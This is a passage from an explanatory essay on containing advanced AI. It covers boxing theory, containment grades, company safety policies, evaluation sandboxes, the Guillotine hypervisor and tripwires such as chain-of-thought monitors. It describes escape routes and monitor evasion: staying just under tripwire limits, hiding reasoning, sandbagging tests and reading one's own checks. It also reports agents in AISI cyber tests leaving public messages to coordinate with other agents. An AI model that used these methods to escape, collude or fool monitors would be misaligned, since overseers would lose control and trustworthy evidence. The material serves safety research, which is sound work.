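Refusing to run a program whenever its safety is in doubt is a general way around the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". The impossibility depends on the requirement to allow everything harmless. A container that runs nothing prevents all harm and is easy to build. A more useful one could give a checking program an hour to prove that a run is safe, and refuse the run if no proof is found. If the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is right, this container never lets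 a harmful program through, but it will turn away some harmless ones, probably including the search through the even numbers.

The paper allows for approximate solutions with a small error rate. A designer can arrange for the errors to be unnecessary refusals, so the theorem's practical consequence is that the system loses some of its usefulness. The theorem also assumes a perfect definition of harm, which nobody has. Real containers are more likely to fail because of a bad definition, a software bug or a persuaded guard than because of the halting problem.

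### The long run and the other developers

If an AI thinks a million times faster than its masters, as in Vinge's comparison, it can do a year's worth of thinking in about 32 seconds. It could spend the equivalent of several years planning an escape while they read a page.

The masters can, however, stop the computer between questions, and a language model ordinarily computes nothing until somebody sends it a request. To rely on this, they would have to keep runs short, but developers now advertise how long their agents can work unattended.

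Vinge also considered building strict rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and that competition would favor the more dangerous kind. Competition would also work against external barriers if they put their users at enough of a disadvantage.

A developer who contains its own AI can't make other developers do the same. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Kaj Sotala points out that successful containment may be of limited benefit if another group later builds an AI and deliberately sets it free. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) gives several reasons someone might do this. A company may want the profits or fear falling behind, a criminal or terrorist may want to cause damage, and other people may believe on ethical or philosophical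 grounds that the AI ought to be free. Its creators might even put it in charge of a large corporation.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance per year of a serious escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one developer builds a perfect box, the chance falls only to 37%. If all ten adopt a mediocre box that halves each developer's risk, it falls to 22%. On these assumptions, a mediocre box that is practical for every developer protects the world better than a perfect one that is practical only for the most careful.

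The objection is therefore a reason to avoid relying on one laboratory's box and to make boxes cheap. A contained AI could also help its developer design safer systems that others then copy. How much this helps depends on how long the careful developer stays ahead and whether the others want the safer design.

### Containment as a way to buy time

Babcock and colleagues share much of this pessimism and want containment only to allow time for testing. A test lasts days or months, so the container doesn't have to hold forever.

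Containment has to be ready early. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from an experiment with a narrower aim. The researchers would then be running it without the precautions they would have taken had they known. They also can't find out in advance how strong the container needs to be, because the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

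The most elaborate plan for using containment temporarily is a model by Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*. The "treacherous turn" of the title, a term from Bostrom, is the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts to act against its owners. Turchin collects more than 50 ideas from the literature and arranges them like the defenses of a nuclear power plant:

- a design that is safe in itself, comparable to a reactor that tends to shut down when something goes wrong;
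- limits on the AI's abilities, especially its ability to improve itself, and automatic shutdown at the first sign of treachery, which play the part of a reactor's control rods;
- isolation from the outside world, comparable to the concrete shell;
- means of stopping an AI that has already escaped, comparable to the exclusion zone around the plant.

He thinks preventing self-improvement matters most, because he expects the outer barriers to fail once an AI is far more intelligent than people. Similarly, a reactor's shell is not built to contain a nuclear explosion.

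Turchin then proposes limiting how often people use the system. Suppose each question to an oracle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster. After 1,000 questions, the chance that no disaster has happened is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. He contrasts this with a self-driving car, which might have to make less than one fatal mistake in a million hours, or 3.6 billion seconds, of driving. An oracle that only has to answer a few important questions, about aging for instance, could be acceptable with much weaker safeguards. He also suggests asking it for a simple program that searches for drugs, so that people need the oracle only once, though they would still have to check the program.

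After 10,000 questions, the chance of having avoided disaster falls to 37%. A chatbot that answers a billion questions would need an error rate of about 1 in 9.5 billion to have the same 90% chance as Turchin's oracle. A plan that depends on rare use therefore can't be carried over to a mass product. These figures don't estimate the danger of present chatbots, because most of their answers are nowhere near able to cause a disaster.

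Turchin's case for layers rests on a similar calculation. If 30 measures each fail 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has some ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, that defeats all 30 measures. The chance of total failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.042, or about 14%, and adding more measures of the same sort will never bring it below 10%. The Fukushima nuclear plant had this kind of shared failure in 2011, when one tsunami flooded most of its backup generators.

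Turchin's model is meant for one program on one computer, and he thinks it might hold an AI of about human level. He guesses that an AI equal to about ten people working together would be useful and still controllable, but he expects one above the level of about 1,000 people to break most of the defenses. He thinks millions of AIs running for many years would eventually break any containment system. He estimates that a complete system would take hundreds or even thousands of people several years to build and cost billions of dollars. He also worries that having such a system would encourage its owners to try more dangerous experiments, much as helmets may encourage motorcyclists to ride faster.

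### Light, medium and heavy containment

In their 2016 and 2017 papers, Babcock and his coauthors start from the drawbacks developers would be willing to accept. They grade containment measures mainly by those drawbacks, including slower computing, extra development work and reduced usefulness.

| Grade | Cost to the developer | Examples from the two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much trouble as using a software library | An off-switch within easy reach; network firewalls; ordinary sandboxing; virtual machines |
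| Medium | Noticeably slower or harder work | Independent supervision in real time, tested with drills; specialized hardware; erasing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled; running the AI under encryption; a data center in a very inaccessible place |

Light containment is for groups that don't expect to build anything dangerous but might do so by accident. Such a group won't accept much inconvenience, so the container has to be simple to install. Medium containment is for developers who know that their system may be near human level. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and the designer must assume that the AI can exploit any weakness that seems theoretically possible. The earlier work of Yampolskiy and Christiano belongs here, and the 2016 paper calls it a "gold standard".

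Grading measures by the burden they impose is a poor guide to how much protection they give. An off-switch adds little burden but is easily defeated, while a remote data center is expensive and still has to send its answers somewhere. The 2017 paper partly corrects this by reserving "heavy" for measures that developers have strong theoretical reason to trust. The grades can also change. A reliable measure that hardly slows the computer counts as medium if it doesn't work with researchers' usual tools, and becomes light when somebody fixes that. The paper calls for more research on low-burden measures partly for this reason.

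They argue that competition rules out heavy measures, because anyone who used them would fall behind. Responsible researchers have a good chance of adopting measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. The limit can be tight in a race. If the leading project needs 12 more months and its rival needs 15, the leader can accept measures that lengthen its remaining work by up to 25%. If a measure made the work ten times slower, the leader would finish almost nine years after the rival.

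The argument assumes that the rival doesn't have to take the same precautions. If a law or an agreement imposed them on both projects, both would finish later but in the same order. Turchin mentions a proposal to build advanced AI as a single international project like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and thinks complex boxing could be useful there. Competition therefore rules out heavy containment by one developer alone, but not necessarily by an industry under common rules. Even then, containment would make the AI less useful to customers, whichever project finished first.

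### Grades based on danger

Most schemes of the 2020s set the strength of protection by the danger rather than the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each could probably stop. The lowest is meant to stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000 on the theft. The highest is meant to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Nevo and colleagues expected protection at that level to take years to develop.

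Companies later adopted these levels as a common measure. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, for instance, recommended a RAND level based on the dangerous abilities a model had reached. A developer can use a scale based on attackers, unlike one based on cost, to judge whether a measure is likely to be enough. However, the scale doesn't show whether a company in a race will pay for the measure.

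A model's weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, so this protection makes sense even while the model is only being studied. But the RAND report is advice, not a requirement, and its security levels describe people, whether outsiders or insiders, trying to get the weights. An AI agent being tested already runs inside the laboratory and can misuse its tools without touching the weights.

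The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of possessing one. Possession was risky because somebody might steal the model or because it might escape during internal use. The company called its protections against theft and escape containment measures, and made a promise that applied long before release: it would stop training more capable models if these protections were not good enough.

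Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the news site Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

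This closely fits the prediction of Babcock and colleagues. A pause is the heaviest measure because it stops the work completely, and Anthropic now makes it conditional on being far enough ahead of its rivals. The policy no longer obliges the company to pause when its guards are inadequate and a rival is close, though this does not mean that Anthropic has stopped guarding models during development.

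OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by their abilities in areas such as cyberattacks. In the April 2025 version, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before the company releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, before anyone outside the company has used it.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It also halted internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical level, the first time it had done so for any model.

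For those three and a half weeks, OpenAI restricted Astra because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. The restriction resembles the container that blocks whatever it can't verify, here applied to a laboratory's own staff. It is also evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, because a company in a very close race accepted delays to its most important product. However, work that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI separately paused some training after security incidents that summer.

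The restrictions at release instead limited what customers could do with Astra. On September 3, OpenAI began offering selected customers a version that refuses advanced requests about computer attacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This limit makes customers less likely to cause an attack, but it doesn't contain the more dangerous version that the testers use. The safety of that version depends on the setting in which the testers run it.

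A weakness of all these company schemes is that the developer writes the rules, judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and can change the rules afterwards. They also leave little time to prepare. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months, whereas Babcock and colleagues expected a secure container to need a long review by independent experts.

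### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run, meaning one for a model at or beyond the current limits of ability. The rule would apply earlier than any restriction on release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them.

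The theorem about harmful programs doesn't rule out safety cases, because a safety case concerns one system in one setting, and regulators can refuse permission when the argument fails. The burden of proof is on the developer, as it is with a container that runs only what it can verify. A safety case can estimate the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable, without offering mathematical certainty.

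A developer could argue in such a case that the partly trained model is unable to do serious damage, or that the barriers around it would hold even if it tried. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and a model that recognizes tests may deliberately do badly on them. The developer would then have to rely more on the container. Containment would be necessary for building a model as well as for testing it, since agents already run programs and use tools during training.

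An industry-wide rule would also answer much of the objection that rivals could gain time by skipping the safety case, at least within the countries that adopted it. But the proposal allows a weak version, in which the company judges its own safety case and always approves it. The proposal's value would depend on who may reject a safety case and what happens to the training run while they decide.

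Developers have not adopted heavy containment for their main systems, but they have kept the lighter measures as part of ordinary security. They used to choose measures by cost and now choose them by what a model can do. Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop when protection falls short, while OpenAI has applied its strictest level to a model before release. The evidence for both changes comes mainly from the companies' own policies and announcements. Requiring safety cases during training is still only a proposal.

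## What a test container has to do

A developer that bases the strength of its barriers on a model's abilities has to run the model to learn what those abilities are. This is the circular problem that *The AGI Containment Problem* describes, in which the tests may themselves be unsafe. For example, testing whether a model can find unknown flaws in software requires giving it software to attack. A model that is good at this may also find flaws in the software used to contain it.

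Babcock and his coauthors did not fully solve this circular problem. They wanted a container that would hold even if the AI were much more intelligent than its developers expected. They also suggested rehearsals in which a human security researcher takes the AI's place and tries to escape. A researcher who gets out can harmlessly report the flaw. But rehearsals reveal only the flaws a person can find, so they can't prove that a container is strong enough for an AI.

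In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes, the restricted environments in which they run code. AISI calls it the first benchmark to do this systematically. Anyone who runs such a test needs a second barrier in case the agent gets through the one being tested.

### An AI that plays Super Mario

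The 2016 paper illustrates the danger with an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is the highest possible score. It explores everything the game lets it do, including exploiting programming errors, which are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have used such errors to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game.

An AI that could edit its own score in a game of Mario might set it to the largest number that fits in the game's score field, 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion. But the program that reports the score to the AI may store it in a larger field, so the AI could get a still higher score by changing the number there. That gives it a reason to look for flaws in the program that imitates the game console, which could let it reach the server that program runs on. It might then discover the internet and other games of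 Mario with low scores that it could raise.

Nobody gave this AI hostile aims or told it to escape. It can find several unrelated flaws in a row, which no game-playing program of 2016 could do. But the story shows why developers can't rely on an AI to recognize where the test ends, since a system built only to maximize its score has no reason to treat the edge of the game as a limit.

A container also has to keep the test results valid, because an AI that knows about the test will probably want to pass even if it lacks the property the developers are testing for.

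### The six requirements

Ideally, developers could treat a run of the AI like a calculation. Adding 2 and 3 on a calculator gives 5 every time and leaves the calculator unchanged. A real computer can depart from this ideal in many ways, and the 2016 paper lists six things a container should do to prevent that.

A test container should block every unintended channel, so that developers know everything the AI exchanges information with. These channels include the internet, radio signals from the circuits, deleted files that are still on the disk, and notes that survive from one test to the next. If one is left open, an AI could affect the outside world during a test that looks normal.

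A test container should protect the logs, which record what the AI did, and the debuggers, which programmers use to pause the AI and inspect its memory. If the AI controls either of them, it can control what developers see. That may be worse than having no record, because developers could release a dangerous system with confidence.

A test container should support reliable checks that shut the AI down when something looks wrong. The AI mustn't be able to remove these checks or study them in detail. If they fail, the developers find out about a problem only when they read the results, which may be too late.

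Runs should be reproducible, so that developers can add measuring instruments, run the AI again on the same inputs and get the same behavior. Any randomness has to come from a seed, a starting number from which a program always generates the same random-looking sequence. If an agent tampers with a file once in 1,000 runs, developers who have the seed can replay that run and look for the cause. Without the seed, they may need another 1,000 runs to see the behavior again and still won't know whether it had the same cause.

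The container should allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to its original state after a test. An AI that could rewrite the firmware might survive even if the developers erased the disk and reinstalled everything. They then couldn't trust any later test on that machine, including tests of other systems.

Finally, tests that run at the same time or on the same hardware need to be isolated from one another. If ten copies of an AI could communicate during testing, their ten passes may be only one piece of evidence, but developers will count them as ten.

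No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though Babcock and his coauthors believed that existing tools and a few new components would be enough to meet them. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) still found "no practical containment solutions".

### Five kinds of barrier

Computer security already had several ways to run code that nobody trusts. Babcock and colleagues sorted them into five kinds.

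| Barrier | How it works | Main weakness for testing an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The computer has no physical connection to outside networks | Leaves the logs and hardware unprotected |
| Safe programming language | The language rules out dangerous operations, such as writing to memory that belongs to another part of the program | Most programs also use components written in unsafe languages |
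| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system disables most of its services before the risky code starts | Flaws in the operating system |
| Virtual machine | The program gets what looks like a whole computer, with an operating system of its own | Flaws in the virtualization software, especially where it handles graphics processors |
| Instruction-level emulation | Another program carries out the AI's machine instructions in software and can inspect each one | Very slow |

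Safe languages matter because an AI is a program and may have bugs. If one of its components mishandled very large numbers, the AI could in theory corrupt its own memory just by processing one.

An air gap surrounds the whole computer, so it doesn't protect the test and the logs from the AI, even though it seems the strongest of the five. If the AI falsifies its test results, its developers may decide that it is safe and connect it themselves, even if the air gap is perfect. An air gap also makes ordinary work harder, and the 2016 paper warns that developers may create their own connections to get around technical problems.

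None of the five was reliable enough to use alone. Babcock and colleagues found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and people were still finding new ones at a rate that suggested many more remained. They therefore proposed nesting the barriers, so that an AI would have to break through the inner layers before it could attack the outer ones. They preferred to combine different kinds, because barriers of the same kind tend to have similar weaknesses.

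Layers also give developers time to react if there are detectors between them. An AI that breaks the inner layer sets off an alarm before it gets through the next. Without detectors, it could spend unlimited time on each layer and keep its progress.

This works only if the AI has to go through the layers. If a developer copies a program the AI wrote and runs it on his own computer, the program bypasses all of them. The 2016 paper treats such routes through the AI's outputs as more critical to defend than the software layers, because they reduce the number of effective barriers.

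Sandboxes were designed for one computer, and Babcock and colleagues did not know how to extend these methods to the many connected computers they expected advanced AI to run on. They imagined a cluster inside a single data center, with no internet connection and a trusted enforcement program running alongside the untrusted AI on each machine.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in deep learning, were the other difficulty because they were harder to confine than ordinary processors. Their control software is very complicated and needs low-level access to the machine. In the virtual machines of 2016, GPUs also shared memory with the host computer but lacked the protections that ordinary processors have. Babcock and colleagues suggested checking and limiting the commands sent to GPUs, but weren't sure how best to deal with the risk.

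### A sandbox for the agent's commands

The testing tools of 2025 avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the model outside the sandbox. In August of that year AISI released a set of sandboxes for Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. As AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it:

1. The model, running on its usual servers, writes a request to execute a command.
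2. Inspect reads the request and passes the command to the sandbox.
3. The command runs there, and Inspect collects the output.
4. Inspect records the exchange and gives the output to the model, which decides what to do next.

Babcock and his coauthors wanted to enclose the AI's computation, while AISI encloses only the commands the AI requests. That is reasonable for a language model, which can act directly only through such commands. The model can use as many GPUs and machines as it needs, because none of them has to fit in the sandbox. The protection of that hardware depends on the security of whoever runs the model. If a model could exploit a flaw in the software that runs it, this sandbox would not stop it, because the exploit would happen outside the sandbox.

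AISI grades isolation on three scales: which tools the agent can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the agent can reach over a network. The least strict option uses containers from the software company Docker. These provide only one layer of what Babcock and his coauthors meant by a container. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine has its own. AISI therefore offers virtual machines for high-risk tests.

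Other testers have adopted these tools, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, which measures what AI agents can do. AISI reported in June 2026 that Apollo Research had given up its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months. Docker now runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine, so programmers can use several layers of containment without building them.

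### What the sandboxes protect

Trustworthy logs are probably the biggest improvement. Inspect keeps its logs outside the sandbox, so an agent can't edit them even if it takes over the whole sandbox. METR's testing platform, Hawk, works in a similar way. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all calls to the model, and the sandbox never receives the password for the model's provider.

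The record can still be incomplete. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for Inspect, warns that the built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output by default and don't report an error when they drop the rest. METR calls its log of outgoing web requests "best effort" and says it can lose entries. These logs also record what a model wrote and did, whereas the 2016 paper called for developers to see the actual computation.

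Testers now routinely reset the software between tests. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each attempt at a task and normally deletes it afterwards. By default, it also blocks a Docker sandbox from changing files on the host, because a malicious agent could rewrite the settings for later tests. Sandboxing makes restoring firmware less urgent, since an agent in a working virtual machine shouldn't have access to the real firmware. But if the agent has already escaped, deleting the sandbox doesn't clean the physical machine.

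Separate sandboxes also isolate tests from each other, and METR adds network rules that stop one attempt from contacting another. But these rules can't keep two agents apart if both can use the public internet. In AISI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with others on the same task. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. No agent had escaped its virtual machine, but AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the leftovers because resetting its own machines couldn't remove them.

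### Why testers open the network

Inspect's and METR's sandboxes both block network access by default. In Inspect, custom settings replace the default Docker sandbox settings, so a tester who supplies them has to turn the network off there too. METR's sandboxes can reach only other parts of the same test and an internal address service unless somebody grants more access. At METR's strict level, they can reach only the outside addresses that the person organizing the tests has listed, even if the task specifies others.

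When METR relays an agent's web traffic through its proxy, it also limits what the agent can do at those addresses. The proxy allows ordinary requests to read a page or download a file but refuses most uploads. METR acknowledges that a request to read something can itself carry information out. Such a request is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and the only sure way to close it is to remove the address from the list.

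Inspect has an option to run a sandbox on a machine with no internet connection, using software the tester installs beforehand. But a tester who uses a company's model over the internet can't air-gap the whole test, because Inspect still has to contact the model.

AISI gave up network isolation in its cybersecurity tests because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the model and because the agents needed to download tools. It said this had been common practice in testing frontier models.

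A test that is too restrictive can also mislead. An agent may fail only because it couldn't download a standard program, and the developers may then conclude that it is less dangerous than it is. Testers could avoid some of these failures by installing the likely tools in the sandbox beforehand, but they can't always predict what an agent will need.

AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models, and after the incident it concluded that it should have reconsidered sooner as models became more capable. It now requires a case-by-case justification for internet access and is building finer network controls for its cybersecurity tests. It says its other tests already had such controls.

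The checks were also weaker than Babcock and his coauthors wanted. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, but the test itself had no monitoring that could block an action. AISI is adding it. METR lets a person approve or reject an agent's actions during a run, but Hawk doesn't yet check automatically that the network settings are correct before a sensitive test, so METR tells testers to inspect the final settings themselves.

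GPUs still make containment harder when the agent's own task needs one. The model runs outside the sandbox, so its calculations don't require a GPU inside, but an agent that trains a small network of its own still needs one there. METR can give an agent access to the whole internet through a proxy that logs every connection, but only if the agent runs in a certain kind of virtual machine and its task doesn't use a GPU.

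### Why identical runs differ

The way companies run language models has hurt reproducibility most. At each step, a model scores every possible next token. At a setting called temperature zero, it should always pick the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text sometimes differs.

Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, so the order of addition can affect the result.

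Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change from one run to the next. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation published that September by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which changes the scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one is selected, and the reply then continues from a different word.

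*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed doesn't prevent this because it controls only the random choice among tokens, not the arithmetic behind their scores. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of replies from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds. Differences were rare and occurred mostly at a few positions in the text.

Rare differences matter more for agents because their runs are long. If one token in 100,000 changes, a 500-token reply has a 0.5% chance of containing a change. For an agent that writes 200,000 tokens, the chance is about 86%. One different command early on can change the rest of the run.

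The differences can also affect test results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls the effect large enough to invalidate a benchmark procedure that ignores it.

Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix, in which the software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the fix produced identical output in 1,000 repeated runs but reduced speed by about 61.5%. Another team later reduced the loss of speed to about 34%. Both losses are within the range that Babcock and colleagues thought responsible developers would accept.

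Testers can use the fix only if they control the servers, and it covers only the model. If an agent reads a news site on Monday, testers can't repeat the run exactly on Friday, because the site will have changed. The agent's software can also change, so the Inspect manual explains how to specify the exact version that a sandbox uses.

A log is a partial substitute, because someone who has the weights can feed the recorded text back through the network and study its internal activity at each step. The recomputed values may differ slightly from the original run's.

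As its subtitle indicates, *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic output and in favor of variability. Testers do need variety, because repeating one run exactly 1,000 times shows only one behavior. But they can get that variety by using 1,000 different seeds and still be able to repeat each run.

Reproducibility would also help with security. If someone can recompute what a model should have written, they can spot a reply that a thief has altered to smuggle out stolen weights. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the concern that an attacker could use small variations in a model's output to learn about a provider's hardware or how busy it is. One request can therefore reveal something about the others on the same server, so poor reproducibility also weakens the isolation between tests.

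### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposed putting the model back inside the box. The design combines a hypervisor, the kind of program that creates and supervises virtual machines, with special hardware and physical switches. It is for models already in use, but it addresses most of the 2016 requirements.

An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises and leaves traces there that can reveal something about it. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and separate memory, with no wiring that lets the model read the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can pause the model's cores, inspect them and erase any hidden information in them. It also stops the model from adding new machine code to its own program, which is meant to prevent self-improvement.

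The model has to send every request for a network, a disk or a GPU through a monitored port. The hypervisor examines the request, passes it on if it seems reasonable, and can record it. This follows Babcock and colleagues' suggestion that developers check the commands a GPU receives. Mickens and colleagues leave open how the system would recognize bad behavior. They treat the detector as a separate component, which could examine the model's internal activity or only its inputs and outputs.

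If the detector raises an alarm, Guillotine can move the model to a stricter level of isolation:

- standard, with normal use through the monitored ports;
- probation, with restricted ports or extra logging;
- severed, with all ports closed but the model's cores still powered so that people can examine them;
- offline, with the power off and the cables disconnected;
- decapitation, with the cables physically damaged, so that somebody has to replace them;
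- immolation, with the whole installation destroyed, for example by fire or flooding.

Seven administrators control these isolation levels. Any three can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. An AI that has persuaded four of them still can't get its restrictions loosened, and the other three can tighten them. The hypervisor and the control console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them.

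Mickens and colleagues want the law to require that models posing systemic risks run on a system like Guillotine, with in-person inspections. They concede that it would make models more expensive to operate, and suggest reducing legal liability for companies that use it.

The Guillotine paper presents a design but no prototype or measurement of how much it would slow a model. Checking every command to a GPU could slow it a lot, since GPUs do most of a model's work. Guillotine systems would also refuse connections from one another, so that models can't work together to improve themselves. Taken literally, this would prevent a large model from spreading its work across several such machines. Agents that write and compile programs would need a separate computer to run them, because Guillotine blocks new machine code. The proposal covers a single machine in much more detail than the 2016 paper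 does, but it doesn't settle how to confine a cluster.

Testers still use the layered sandbox, but they now run the model outside it. They routinely protect their logs and start each test with fresh software, and they keep tests separate from one another as long as the agents stay offline. Their use of network isolation and live checks varies by test. Exact reproducibility is available but uncommon on commercial servers. The evidence comes mostly from AISI's and METR's manuals, which describe how their tools should work but not how often testers set them up correctly.

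## Alarms that stop a running system

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but warning people that the agent is trying to get out takes a separate check. Reliable checks were among the six requirements for a test container. A tripwire is a check that monitors a running AI and halts it, or raises an alarm, when it detects a sign of danger. Bostrom suggested tripwires in *Superintelligence*, and the 2017 guidelines considered how to build them.

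### Technical and semantic tripwires

Babcock and colleagues divided tripwires into two kinds. A technical tripwire monitors how a program executes, and might go off if the AI rewrites its own code or if code runs in a part of the computer where none should. A semantic tripwire monitors the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, and might go off if the AI starts planning to deceive its developers.

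They thought researchers could start on the technical kind immediately. They also suggested adapting honeypots, the decoys that security engineers set for intruders, into fake escape routes. One decoy could be a file that seems to contain an administrator's password. An agent with an ordinary task has no reason to use that password, so an attempt to log in with it is strong evidence of trouble.

Semantic tripwires could not yet be built in 2017. Babcock and colleagues compared them to the "assert" statement in programming, which stops a program if some condition is false. A bank's programmer can write one that stops the program if a balance falls below zero, because she knows which variable holds the balance. To write one for "the AI is not planning to deceive us", she would have to know where the AI stores its plans and in what form, and nobody had yet developed most of the algorithms that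 such an AI would use.

An assert statement also sits in the program's own code. An AI that could read its own memory might find the tripwire and work out how to avoid it. If the tripwire stops any program that copies 1,000 files in an hour, an AI that knows the limit can copy 999. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted to keep tripwires out of memory the AI can read.

### Why most alarms can be false

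People can defeat a tripwire too. Babcock and colleagues warned that if a tripwire seems to go off for no reason, developers may ignore it or turn it off, "to disastrous effect". Even an accurate tripwire can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare.

Suppose an agent runs a million sessions and tries to break out in one of every 10,000. The tripwire catches 99% of the attempts and goes off by mistake in 1% of the other sessions. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

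| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 100 | 99 |
| Innocent sessions | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

The guards will see about 101 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, they will spend 1,683 hours checking them all, and they could easily give up.

A less sensitive tripwire would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attempts. Adding a second check on the alarms is often better. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will pass on about 98 real attempts and 100 false alarms, so roughly half of what reaches the guards will be real. The second check examines only about 1% of the sessions, so it can be practical even if it is slow and expensive.

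### Reasoning that people can read

Semantic tripwires became practical when developers began training models to reason in writing before they answer or act. This chain of thought is mostly ordinary language, so a person or another model can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed having an automated monitor read this text and flag signs of misbehavior. The developer could then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. Some models had already written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. The paper's many contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

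A model might write down a plan like that because it tends to write out its reasoning, and on hard tasks it may have to. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, networks that process each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upward through the stack and returns to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it in again. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. For a calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to pass its intermediate results through the written text at least nine times.

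Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. The model has to write something, but people may not understand it. A model could in principle give words private meanings, although its training on human text makes it inclined to use them normally. It might also write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. And some dangerous actions, such as deleting a database with a single command, take hardly any thought.

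Experiments have confirmed that a model's written reasoning can leave things out. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 test in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Following a hint takes little reasoning, so these figures don't show how much a model can hide on a task that forces it to think in writing. Exame also cites later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it.

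Developers therefore need to measure how much a monitor can learn from the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the text on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to publish such measurements and use them in decisions, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model if training has made it harder to monitor. OpenAI has since released much of its own test suite and added results to the system cards of several older models.

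### Reading the network's activity

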